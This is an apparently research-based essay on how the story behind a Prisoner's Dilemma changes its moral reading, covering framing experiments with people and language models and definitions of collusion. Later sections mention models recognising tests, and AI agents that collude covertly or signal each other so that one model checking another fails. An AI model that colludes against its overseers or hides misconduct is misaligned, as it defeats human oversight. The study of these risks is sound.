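In the arms story, the first state to build lowers the social total by 3 and the second lowers it by another 5, so the equilibrium is the worst outcome for society. In the price story, each firm that cuts its price raises the total by 1, so the equilibrium is the best outcome. Conversable Economist points out that antitrust policy can exploit this by making it harder for big firms to cooperate on prices and relying on their incentive to compete.

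The reversal happens only if the outsiders lose more than the two players gain. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gives the players 4 more points in total. If the customers lost only 3, high prices would still give the larger simple total, 3 against 2 with competition. Someone could still object that the customers are poorer or have done nothing to deserve the loss, but that objection would rest on fairness, not on the size of the total.

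A common moral reading of the Prisoner's Dilemma overlooks people outside the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interpretation on which the players choose between selfishness and "socially desirable altruism", since each cooperative move benefits the other player. David Gauthier and other philosophers have drawn conclusions about the nature of morality from the fact that both players prefer the outcome of the altruistic moves. In the matrix, Row's cooperation gives Column 3 or 4 extra points. But in the price story, the firm that keeps its price high is being generous to a rival at its customers' expense. The altruism is socially desirable only in the arms story, even though the players' payoffs are the same in both.

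Tucker's story already had an outsider of this kind, the prosecutor, who chose the terms of the offer but is not a player. In Conversable Economist's version, the prisoners serve 4 years in total if both stay silent, 9 if one confesses and 10 if both confess, and the prosecutor hopes both will confess. The prisoners cooperate to avoid punishment, which Conversable Economist says may obviously be bad for society.

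Whether the public should share that hope depends on whether the prisoners committed the crime, which the matrix doesn't show. If they did, their silence may put two robbers back on the street, but if they didn't, two confessions would send innocent people to prison and leave the real robbers free. In both cases the prisoners face the same possible sentences and have the same reason to confess. Teachers who use the story to show how hard it is to achieve the common good usually mean the good of the two suspects.

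### A shared part and a conflicting part

Within the matrix itself, one can separate what the two players have in common from what divides them. Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, split any two-player game into a cooperative and a competitive component. A shorter article, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), gives the formula. If Row's payoff in a cell is *A* and Column's is *B*, then

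(*A*, *B*) = ((*A* + *B*)/2, (*A* + *B*)/2) + ((*A* − *B*)/2, (*B* − *A*)/2).

A two-player game can be split in exactly one way into a shared part and a conflicting part. The shared part gives both players the average of their two payoffs, as if they were a team. The conflicting part gives each player half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so whatever one gains the other loses.

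| Row's action, Column's action | Payoffs | Shared part | Conflicting part |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

With the shared part alone, Row would cooperate, gaining 0.5 against a cooperator (3 instead of 2.5) and 1.5 against a defector (2.5 instead of 1). With the conflicting part alone, Row would defect, gaining 2.5 in either case. Adding the two parts gives a net gain from defecting of 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, as in the original matrix. The players have a common interest in cooperating, but their incentive to get ahead of each other is stronger.

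Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out how two players should divide the gains from cooperation when they can pay each other. They take the best cell of the shared part, then adjust for what the stronger player could secure in the conflicting part. In the 2011 article's example, the best cell gives Row 600 and Column 80, an average of 340 each. Row could also guarantee itself 100 in the conflicting part, so the formula adds 100 to Row's share and takes 100 from Column's, leaving Row with 440 and Column with 240. The players reach this division by choosing the best cell and having Row pay Column 160. According to Kalai and Kalai, all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions of this type, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, give the same result for two-player games that allow such payments.

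In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the best cell in the shared part of the game, and neither player has an advantage in the conflicting part, so the solution gives each player 3. Mutual cooperation is a sensible recommendation for the two states, but for the two firms the same calculation recommends keeping prices high. The shared part includes only the two firms' payoffs, and the formula has no term that could represent the customers.

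The split also assumes that the two players' payoffs are in comparable units, which the dilemma itself does not require. Suppose the units for Column's payoffs are halved, so the numbers double to 10, 6, 2 and 0. Column's preferences and incentives are unchanged, and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the average payoff is now 4.5 when both cooperate and 5 when only Column defects, so the best outcome in the shared part has changed from mutual cooperation to Column exploiting Row.

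To rule this out, someone has to set how many of Row's points equal one of Column's. In their draft *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), Kalai and Kalai do this by assuming that payoffs are money, or can be measured in money, and that each player's payoff is the sum received. That may be accurate enough for two large firms, but it is harder to accept when the sums are meant to measure well-being, since an extra pound usually matters more to a poor customer than to a profitable company. The social totals of 8, 5 and 0 and of 0, 1 and 2 depend on the same kind of assumption.

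### When undercutting counts as defection

So far "defect" has been only a label for an action. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a definition in *What counts as defection?* that would apply to any game. The informal idea is that a player defects by increasing its own payoff at the expense of the group. To make it exact, Turner starts from what all the players are currently doing, called a strategy profile *s*, and gives each player *j* a weight *α*<sub>j</sub> of zero or more. If player *i* switches to action *a* while the others' strategies, *s*<sub>−i</sub>, stay the same, the switch is a defection when it meets two conditions:

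- Personal gain: *P*<sub>i</sub>(*a*, *s*<sub>−i</sub>) > *P*<sub>i</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>−i</sub>)
- Social loss: Σ *α*<sub>j</sub>*P*<sub>j</sub>(*a*, *s*<sub>−i</sub>) < Σ *α*<sub>j</sub>*P*<sub>j</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>−i</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>j</sub> is player *j*'s payoff, and the sums are over everyone in the group. The player must gain, and the group's weighted total must fall.

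Turner's definition does not always agree with the label "defect", even when there are no outsiders. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and equal weights, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 and reduces the pair's total from 6 to 5, so the label fits the definition. If the payoff for defecting alone were 8, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same move would raise the total from 6 to 8 and so would not be a defection in Turner's sense.

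In the price story, a firm that undercuts its partner raises its own payoff from 3 to 5. If the group includes only the two firms, their total falls from 6 to 5, so the firm has defected. If the group also includes the customers, with the same weight as the firms, the total rises from 0 to 1, so the firm has not defected. The partner loses 3, but the undercutting firm and the customers gain 2 each. Economists call this a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full, whether or not they do.

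Between these two cases, the answer depends on the customers' weight. Suppose each firm has a weight of 1 and the customers have a weight of *w*. The first price cut changes the weighted total from 6 − 6*w* to 5 − 4*w*, which is a loss if *w* is below one half. When the other firm follows, the total changes from 5 − 4*w* to 2, which is a loss if *w* is below three quarters. With a weight of 0.6, the totals are 2.4, 2.6 and 2, so the second firm to cut its price defects but the first does not. But in the arms story, building weapons is a defection whatever weight the other countries get, because their payoffs fall along with the pair's total.

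Turner defines cooperation as keeping to a strategy profile despite an opportunity for defection. By this definition, two firms that keep prices high are cooperating if only the firms' payoffs count, since each could gain at the pair's expense by cutting its price. If the customers' payoffs count equally, every price cut raises the total payoff, so the firms have no opportunity for defection and their high prices are not cooperation. People who disagree about whether a cartel is cooperative may agree on every payoff and action, and differ only about who belongs to the group.

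It follows from the two conditions that nobody can defect against a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by switching alone. A Pareto improvement is never a defection, because it cannot lower a weighted total. With equal weights, defection is impossible when the payoffs always add up to the same amount, as in matching pennies. When all players have the same payoff, it is impossible under any weights. Dafoe and colleagues use "cooperation" more widely in this respect, since they also see opportunities for it in games of pure common interest, where nobody can defect in Turner's sense.

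Turner suggests using the definition to classify the behaviour of learning programs. In one experiment, programs collect apples and can zap each other with beams, and the researchers called zapping a defection. A researcher could instead use the definition by choosing a pattern of play without zapping and calculating whether a program that starts to zap gains at the group's expense, though Turner concedes that somebody still has to choose the pattern.

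Somebody also has to choose the weights, and this choice matters more for the cartel. Turner says that they might reflect a social agreement as people perceive it, or the result of a bargaining process. These could lead to opposite verdicts on the price cut. If the firms bargain over the weights between themselves, they have no reason to give the customers any weight, and undercutting is a defection. If the weights reflect what most people in the city think, the customers will probably count, and undercutting may be a public service. The definition makes it clear that the disagreement is about the weights, but it doesn't determine which weights to use.

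### Putting the outsiders into the matrix

A game theorist might reply that the matrix for the price story is incomplete. If customers are affected, they should be in the game, and then the two stories will have different payoffs. A third player with only one available action can represent the outsiders, giving each cell three payoffs.

| Outcome | Arms: the two states, other countries | Prices: the two firms, customers |
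|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, −6 |
| One defects | 5, 0, 0 | 5, 0, −4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |

The objection is partly right. With three payoffs in each cell, a reader can see that the games differ without being told a story. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is still a Pareto improvement in the arms game, where all three payoffs rise, but not in the price game, where the customers lose 6. The shared part changes too. The 2010 draft notes that the split extends easily to more than two players, and the obvious extension gives everyone the average of all the payoffs. In the arms game this average falls from 8/3 to 5/3 to 0 as first one state and then the other defects, so the shared part still favours cooperating. In the price game it rises from 0 to 1/3 to 2/3, so the shared part now favours cutting prices.

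The larger matrix does not change what the firms will do, because their payoffs are the same as before. They have the same dominant action and can keep prices high over repeated rounds under the same conditions. Giving the customers a real choice may not help either. Suppose customers can refuse to buy, but would lose 8 by going without and only 6 by paying the high price. They will pay, and firms that foresee this can ignore the threat of a boycott.

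Adding the customers' payoff to each cell also doesn't show that anyone should break up the cartel. Moving from high prices to competition is not a Pareto improvement, because each firm drops from 3 to 1, and moving back is not one either, because the customers lose 6. Preferring competition requires deciding that the customers' gain of 6 outweighs the firms' combined loss of 4, which again means comparing points between people and choosing weights.

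It is also unclear when the matrix would be complete. Suppose the two firms sell coal, and people burn less of it when prices are high. The neighbours gain 3 in cleaner air if both firms keep prices high, 1 if only one does, and nothing if they compete. Adding the neighbours changes the social totals for these three cases from 0, 1 and 2 to 3, 2 and 2, so society now does best when both firms keep prices high. We could also add the miners, the pensioners who own shares in the firms, and people not yet born. Each addition can reverse the result, and no rule of game theory determines where to stop. Whoever draws up the matrix has to decide whose interests count, using knowledge of the situation that the matrix is supposed to represent.

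Even a matrix that listed a payoff for everyone on earth would leave out what happened before the players chose. Two firms that fixed their prices at a secret meeting could have the same payoffs in every cell as two firms that never communicated, and their customers' payoffs could be the same too. The meeting makes no difference to someone who objects to high prices only because of their effects. But anyone who thinks the firms that met did something worse, or something of a different kind, needs to know what they agreed, which adding more payoffs to the matrix would not show.

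## Does the story change how people and AI models play?

Changing the story would not change how players play if the points in the matrix captured everything they care about and the story gave them no information about each other. Researchers test this with *framing* experiments, in which they keep the payoffs the same and change the description. In one of the earliest, published in 1958, Deutsch told some participants in a Prisoner's Dilemma to think of themselves as partners who cared about each other's welfare, and told others that their only motive should be to win money for themselves. The instructions affected how people played, but Deutsch had more or less told them what to want.

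Later researchers changed only a few words. Eiser and Bhavnani (1974) told some participants that the game represented "international negotiations" and others that it represented "economic bargaining", which are close to the arms and price stories. According to *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, the first group cooperated more. But neither label mentions outsiders. Participants may have expected businesspeople to bargain harder than diplomats, without thinking about customers at all.

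### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play the same Prisoner's Dilemma under two different names, a design summarised in *Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2012). In the first study, 48 male college students, selected by how likely their peers thought they were to cooperate, played seven rounds of either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". In the second, 40 Israeli pilot trainees played either the "Bursa Game", named after the stock exchange, or the "Kommuna Game". Players in both studies cooperated significantly more under the community name. The students' reputations among their peers did not predict whether they cooperated.

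The trainees expected more cooperation from one another in the Kommuna Game. Their flight instructors, who only had to predict the results, expected the same results under both names. A separate group of students also underestimated how much the name would matter. So the players reacted to the game's name more strongly than observers expected.

Both samples were small, and the repeated rounds make the results harder to interpret. Even a selfish player may cooperate at the start of a seven-round game to encourage the other player to do the same. Ellingsen and colleagues therefore had 448 first-year students taking an economics course in Stockholm play a single round. Two cooperators earned 50 Swedish kronor each, and two defectors earned 20 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 5. The instructions called the actions A and B and differed only in the name of the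 game. In the "Stock Market Game", 26.4 per cent cooperated, compared with 44.9 per cent in the "Community Game".

### Expectations or values?

The name might have changed what students wanted, for example by making them care more about the other player's earnings. In that case, the sums of money were not their true payoffs. Or the name might have changed only what they expected the other player to do.

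Expectations about the other player's choice make no difference to a player who cares only about money, because defecting always earns more. But many people are willing to cooperate if the other player does too. Suppose a player feels each krona of advantage over the other as a loss of *b* kronor. Defecting against a cooperator earns 80 and puts the player 75 ahead, so it is worth 80 − 75*b*, compared with 50 for cooperating. If *b* is 0.6, defecting is worth only 35, and the player prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, the same player still prefers to defect, because defecting earns 20 and cooperating earns 5.

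If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 5 + 45*q* to this player and defecting is worth 20 + 15*q*. Cooperating is better when *q* is above one half. A friendly name that raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 will change the player's choice from defecting to cooperating, even if *b* stays the same. A name could also affect the choice by changing *b*. If *b* fell to 0.2, defecting against a cooperator would be worth 65, and the player would defect whatever it expected the other player to do.

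Ellingsen and colleagues separated the two explanations by letting one player move after the other. The second player does not have to guess what the first will do, so the name can affect the second player's choice only by changing what that player values. They had 272 students play this version, and those moving second said in advance how they would respond to each possible move. These students repaid cooperation about equally often under both names, and the name made no significant difference to what the first players chose.

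They also gave students a partner who had no choice. A computer picked the partner's action, cooperating as often as real players had when the game had the same name, and the partner knew nothing about the game. Cooperation was 26.8 per cent in the Stock Market Game and 28.7 per cent in the Community Game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up with 137 decision-makers, the partner still had no choice but could see the game and what the student did. The name again made no difference, so students were probably not cooperating in the Community Game just to look good.

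The results with the computer don't fit the simple model above. A player who only dislikes being ahead should treat a computer that cooperates 45 per cent of the time the same way as a person who cooperates that often. Ellingsen and colleagues prefer a model in which people are generous to a partner who has less, unless they think the partner is selfish. Players can't learn anything about a partner's character from a choice made by a computer, so a friendly name gives them less reason to cooperate than it does when a person chooses.

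The evidence from these experiments is weaker than the total number of students suggests. Students from two colleges took part in the first experiment, but only one college, the Stockholm School of Economics, supplied the decision-makers for the other two experiments. In the first experiment, its students cooperated 20.7 per cent of the time in the Stock Market Game and 34.6 per cent in the Community Game, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is therefore less surprising that later students at the same school showed no effect. The experiments also ran in different years, before and after the financial crisis, which may have changed what students thought of stock markets. Ellingsen and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a single study that compares simultaneous and sequential play.

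*Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2020) compared two other games within the same pool of participants. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each had 100 tokens. Some pairs decided how many of their own tokens to transfer to the other player, and the experimenters doubled that amount. Other pairs decided how many of the other player's tokens to transfer to themselves, and the experimenters doubled what was left. Giving away 30 tokens in the first version has the same effect on earnings as leaving 30 in the second. The 106 participants cooperated more than twice as much, on average, in the giving version, and expected more cooperation from each other.

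Changing the direction of the transfer had no significant effect in a *dictator game*, where one player decides how to divide the tokens and the other makes no decision. A dictator has no reason to predict what the other player will do, so this result also suggests that the description affects choices by changing what players expect from each other. However, Goerg and colleagues asked about expectations after the players had chosen, so some people may have given answers that justified their choice.

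If a name mainly changes expectations, its effect should depend on what a particular group associates with it. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players moved in sequence over several rounds and contributed more in the "Wall Street" game than in the "Community" game. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs about each other. Ellingsen and colleagues mention another experiment in which the community label failed to raise cooperation, apparently because participants had a low opinion of their own community. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed results for the labels, but finds that people's social preferences and beliefs both predict how much they contribute.

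A game described without a story is not a neutral comparison. *Games as frames* (Ockenfels and Schier, 2020) concludes from its experiments that no game description is neutral, because incentives that align players or set them against each other are themselves a cue. Goerg and colleagues cite a study by Engel and Rand (2014) in which people given a neutrally worded description behaved like those given a cooperative one. If people cooperate less with a competitive story than with a bare matrix, those shown the matrix may have imagined a friendly story of their own.

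### Telling stories to language models

These experiments are easier to run on language models, since a researcher can give the same model the same game hundreds of times. Lorè and Heydari (2023) did this in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which are now several generations old. They combined four games with five contexts: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between two chief executives, two industry leaders making a joint commitment on environmental regulations, two colleagues competing for a promotion, and two friends seeking a compromise. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

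GPT-3.5 defected most of the time, and its choices depended more on the context than on the game. GPT-4's choices depended more on the game, and in most cases it either always cooperated or always defected. In the story about friends, however, GPT-4 cooperated in every game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. LLaMa-2's choices depended on both the game and the context.

The meeting between chief executives and the environmental commitment are the closest contexts to a price cartel and a public good. The models did not behave in opposite ways in the two. GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate less in both than it did as a friend or a head of state, and GPT-4 mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma in every context except friendship. But this was not a direct test, because two chief executives can meet for many reasons besides fixing prices.

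Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested far more models, 82 from 11 families, with a vote instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Voters who pick A always survive, while those who pick B die if fewer than half of all voters pick B. Wang and Zhang stated these rules directly in one prompt, starting with the voter's own survival. In the other, they wrote that everyone would survive if most people chose B, and that those who chose B would die if most chose A. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models picked B in 4.3 per cent of answers to the first prompt and 68.8 per cent of those to the second.

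The size of the shift varied between model families. The three Mistral models never chose B under the first wording and always did under the second, while the three DeepSeek models went only from 25 to 35 per cent. Wang and Zhang describe the two prompts as logically equivalent, and they do imply the same result for every voter except in an exact tie, which the second prompt does not cover. But only the first prompt states that A is safe. With the second, a model has to work this out, and some of the shift may come from models failing to do so. The researchers also set the randomness of the answers low, so 20 answers from one model are weaker evidence than 20 independent decisions.

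In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, a new story made little difference. The models played a public goods game, in which each player decides how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot that benefits the whole group. When the researchers replaced the technical rules with a narrative, a Llama model still contributed about 94 per cent of its tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed somewhat more with the narrative but still kept most of its tokens. The researchers attribute the models' behaviour mainly to strategic calculation, but they ran the narrative version only once, compared with five times for the original.

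Multiplying every payoff by ten can affect play even though it leaves the incentives unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with ten payoff scales and five languages. The scale substantially changed how often models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more after instructions to be selfish than after instructions to be cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after the cooperative instructions.

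Models also differ greatly when they read the same stories. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, including 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country faces the same decision. Among the 15 models tested, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action in 98 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 9 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent.

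These figures show how models differ, but they do not isolate the effect of a story. They also do not count effects on outsiders, because Cobben and colleagues define the socially optimal outcome as the one that gives the two players the highest total payoff. By that measure, two firms that kept their prices high would count as a success.

### What would explain the models' behaviour?

A story could change how a person or a model predicts the other player will act, or what they treat as a good result. A language model may also repeat what people usually write about a famous game if the prompt resembles one that appeared many times in its training text.

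Some of GPT-4's explanations in the study by Lorè and Heydari suggest that the story changed how the model understood the game. When it played as a friend, it stressed the value of a long relationship, although the instructions described no such future benefit. If that explanation is accurate, the points in the payoff matrix don't fully measure what GPT-4 was pursuing. But a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice.

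GPT-4 also often described other games as versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It was hostile in Snowdrift, a game in which a player does better by cooperating if the other defects. GPT-4 may have fallen back on a familiar game, though poor reasoning could produce the same mistake. Familiarity could also explain the effect of payoff scale if models had often seen 5, 3, 1 and 0 together but rarely 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Researchers could check this by comparing familiar payoffs with unfamiliar ones of about the same size.

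The experiments with people suggest several ways to distinguish between the explanations for models' behavior. The table shows the result each explanation would predict if it alone applied.

| Test | The story changes expectations | The story changes values | The model recognises a famous game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sees the other player's move before choosing | The story no longer matters | The story still matters | The story can still matter |
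| The prompt states how likely the other player is to cooperate | The story no longer matters | The story still matters | The story can still matter |
| The model divides a sum alone, as in a dictator game | The story does not matter | The story still matters | The story matters less, unless this game is familiar too |
| The prisoners' story stays, but new payoffs make cooperating best whatever the other does | The model cooperates | The model usually cooperates | The model may still defect |

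The last test is the most useful for detecting recognition, because its payoffs give a model no selfish reason to defect. Lorè and Heydari used a game with such payoffs, called Prisoner's Delight, but without the prisoners' story. GPT-4 always cooperated in it, while GPT-3.5 often defected. So GPT-4 was not simply repeating the standard answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma in every game, even if it sometimes confused one game with another.

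A direct comparison between a cartel and a public good would need an extra step to explain why a model plays them differently. Suppose a researcher gives a model the matrix with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, once as two firms setting prices and once as two states limiting arms, and the model cooperates only in the arms story. The model may care about the customers, or it may expect firms to undercut each other. To test this, the researcher could state the effect on outsiders in numbers and vary it independently of the story, so that high prices harm outsiders in one prompt and help them in another. The model's choices should change with those numbers if it cares about outsiders, but not if it reacts only to the word "prices".

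This also affects how to judge a model whose behaviour changes with the story. If the points are only a score, changing an answer because someone multiplied them by ten is clearly a fault. But a designer who cares about social welfare may want a model that agrees to limit weapons and refuses to keep prices high. A researcher who treats every framing effect as an error would rate that model below one that cooperates in both cases.

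### Is another Prisoner's Dilemma test worth running?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that more experiments of this kind are unlikely to show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Simple games are too unlike real situations, she says, and in complicated games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Current models are also very sensitive to context, and their training data probably included the classic games. They may not pursue goals consistently enough for "cooperate" or "defect" to reflect any strategy, so a model that cooperates out of incompetence could give false reassurance. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

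The framing experiments support her point about context. If a new wording can raise the share of one answer from 4.3 to 68.8 per cent, a single cooperation rate for a model means little unless the researcher also reports the prompt. Her claim that models are not very strategic seems weaker for some of the models that Cobben and colleagues tested. DeepSeek V3.2 cooperated in only 8 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, but chose the best action in essentially all the scenarios where the players' interests did not conflict. A player that follows its own incentives would do roughly the same.

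Cobben and colleagues also had a model check the reasoning of ten other models for signs that they recognised they were being tested. It found such signs in 0.34 per cent of cases on average. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and it can recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma without inferring that it is being tested.

Tilli proposes that researchers study the properties of agents instead. They would test how a given property affects the results when agents interact, and separately measure how strongly a particular agent has it. She lists 27 properties in five groups, covering an agent's motives, its understanding of itself and others, communication and commitment, social norms, and strategy. For example, researchers could test whether an agent keeps a promise when doing so leaves it worse off, using many different tasks so that the result doesn't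 depend on one wording.

The experiments by Goerg and colleagues give this proposal some support, at least for people. Generosity in the dictator game barely changed with the description, while cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which also depends on what players expect of each other, changed a great deal. Measuring one property at a time may therefore produce steadier results. But researchers still have to use prompts to measure a model's altruism or trustworthiness, and those prompts can have framing effects too. Using many tasks reduces the problem only if the tasks resemble the situations the agent will work in. Tilli notes that the results may depend on how researchers define each property, and that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another.

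She still thinks simulated games can help check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted, which is close to how Ellingsen and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma. They learned more by changing the order of moves than they would have by measuring another average cooperation rate. The same method could show whether a model cooperates because it expects others to or because it values the result.

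Tilli's list of properties includes consistency, which covers whether an agent responds the same way to the same game structure. Framing experiments measure this directly. She does not claim that the listed properties are desirable, and this kind of consistency may not be, because a perfectly consistent agent would help two firms keep prices high as readily as it would help two states limit their weapons. The list also includes altruism, which concerns whether an agent strives for higher social welfare. To test that with the price story, a researcher would have to tell the agent about the customers.

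## Definitions of collusion

If the managers of two firms meet in secret and agree to keep prices high, lawyers, economists and AI researchers will all say that the firms are colluding. They define the word differently, though, because they use it for different purposes. A court has to decide what firms may not do, while an economist wants to explain why high prices last. Four less obvious cases help to bring out the differences:

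- Some friends secretly plan a surprise party for another friend, who enjoys it.
- Two business partners improve their business plan and win customers from their rivals. Everyone knows that they work together.
- An AI agent reviews another AI agent's work and reports its misconduct to the human responsible for both.
- Two sellers keep their prices high without communicating. Each can see the other's prices, and each expects the other to answer a price cut with one of its own.

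### Secret agreements and unlawful ones

In everyday English, collusion is a secret agreement, and dictionary definitions often include an illegal or deceitful purpose. Secrecy is a convenient test for people who oversee AI agents, since agents that conceal an arrangement may well be working against their overseers. But collusion can also be public. The oil-exporting countries in OPEC announce their production limits, and buyers pay more even though they know about the arrangement.

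Some organisations define collusion by its purpose instead. The United Nations Development Programme's *Collusion or collusive practice* describes an arrangement between two or more parties "designed to achieve an improper purpose", including improperly influencing what someone else does. This definition can cover open arrangements, but someone has to decide which purposes are improper.

In competition law, collusion depends on agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts now take this to mean an agreement among competitors to limit competition, according to *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019). The US Supreme Court has described such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" and as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

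Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between businesses whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It also prohibits "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement, with the same object or effect. For example, two firms might tell each other what they plan to charge without promising anything.

Courts also consider how the firms reached their understanding. Harrington finds that successful plaintiffs have almost always had evidence of an overt act of communication. Firms that only watch each other's prices usually stay within the law, even if each knows what the other is doing. As Judge Richard Posner put it, Section 1 "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". One practical reason for this limit is that a judge can order managers to stop meeting but can hardly order a firm to ignore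 its rival's published prices.

The limit leaves a gap when software sets prices. Harrington argues that nobody has violated Section 1 if two firms independently adopt learning programs and the programs arrive at high prices without any help from the managers. Brambilla's *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2025) finds a similar gap in Article 101 when programs coordinate prices without human input or an explicit agreement.

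### Rewards and punishments

Economists define collusion without reference to the law. Harrington points out that representatives of Pope Paul II and King Ferdinand of Naples restricted competition in the sale of alum more than four centuries before the Sherman Act. In his definition, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to an outcome above the competitive level and punish it for departing from that outcome. The competitive level is what firms would charge without coordinating.

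High prices alone are not collusion, because firms could also get them by persuading the government to set a minimum price. Harrington looks at whether each firm's price today affects what its rivals will do tomorrow. Under the grim rule it does, because a single price cut ends the high prices for good.

Harrington compares collusion to a contract that the firms enforce themselves. The punishment for cutting prices has to be severe enough to make a cut unprofitable, and credible, meaning that the other firms would find it in their own interest to carry it out. Because no firm wants to keep its prices high alone, the firms also need some mutual understanding that they will all keep prices high and punish any firm that cuts them.

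Imagine two programs that charge the high price in every round, whatever the other does. Customers pay as much as they would under the grim rule, but the programs are not colluding in this sense, because neither ever punishes the other. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) suggests that such cases may matter in practice. It found no evidence of credible threats between the pairs of pretrained pricing programs it studied, and concluded that realistic collusion may not rely on them. These high prices might not last, because a rival that noticed the lack of punishment would undercut them, but customers would overpay until then.

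Harrington says that collusion harms consumers, but his definition doesn't mention them. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) adds the harm to the definition. It uses a *simple penal code*, which is a plan with one path for normal play, *Q*<sup>0</sup>, and a separate punishment path for each player. If a player departs from the plan, everyone switches to that player's punishment path. The plan is collusive if it does more than repeat the Nash equilibrium and if

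*W*(*Q*<sup>0</sup>) < *W*(*Q*<sup>Nash</sup>),

where *W* is the welfare of a third party. Two grim firms meet this condition, because their customers get −6 in each round instead of 0. Two states that use the grim rule to limit their arms follow the same plan, but people in other countries gain from it, so the states are not colluding.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is *explicit* if the parties communicate or make an agreement, and *tacit* if they do neither. For example, two firms collude explicitly if they settle on the grim rule at a meeting, and tacitly if they arrive at it by watching each other's prices.

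The distinction is harder to apply to AI agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents may communicate in ways very different from ours. For instance, a pricing program might announce a coming increase by posting a price that ends in 7. Agents can also act together because of a common cause, without exchanging anything. If two shops use copies of the same program, both copies may raise prices on the same morning because they react in the same way to the same news.

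Researchers also draw the line between explicit and tacit coordination in different places. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts direct messages and centralised control as explicit coordination. It treats coordination as tacit when it arises from shared incentives, or from agents adapting to each other without direct communication.

### Side deals against a principal

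Collusion can also occur inside an organisation. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the economist Jean Tirole (1986) studied an employer who hires a supervisor to gather information about a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker's job was easy, and can hide this evidence but cannot forge it. Collusion here is a side deal between the supervisor and the worker against the employer, their principal. For example, the worker might offer the supervisor a bribe or a favour to keep quiet.

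Tirole asked how an employer should design contracts when a worker can bribe a supervisor to hide evidence. Suppose the employer pays the worker 10 for a hard job and 6 for an easy one. If the job was easy, hiding the evidence of that is worth 4 to the worker. Suppose also that the worker can offer only favours, which are worth half as much to the supervisor as they cost the worker. The worker can then offer the supervisor at most 2. An employer who pays the supervisor 2.5 for handing over the evidence will outbid the worker and still save 1.5.

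Under this definition, collusion requires a principal to whom the supervisor owes loyalty, but not customers or a market. AI developers are in a similar position to the principal when they use one model to check another's work. Hammond and colleagues warn that many promising approaches to AI safety rely on agents not cooperating with each other and may fail if the agents learn to collude without our knowledge.

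### Benefit at a victim's expense

In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) wanted a definition that would cover learning agents in general, so that they could study how changing a game might prevent collusion. People usually take collusion to have three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues keep only the third. They drop secrecy because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the agents hide their actions. They drop intention for the same reason, and because they do not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) restate the definition and the reasons for it in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*.

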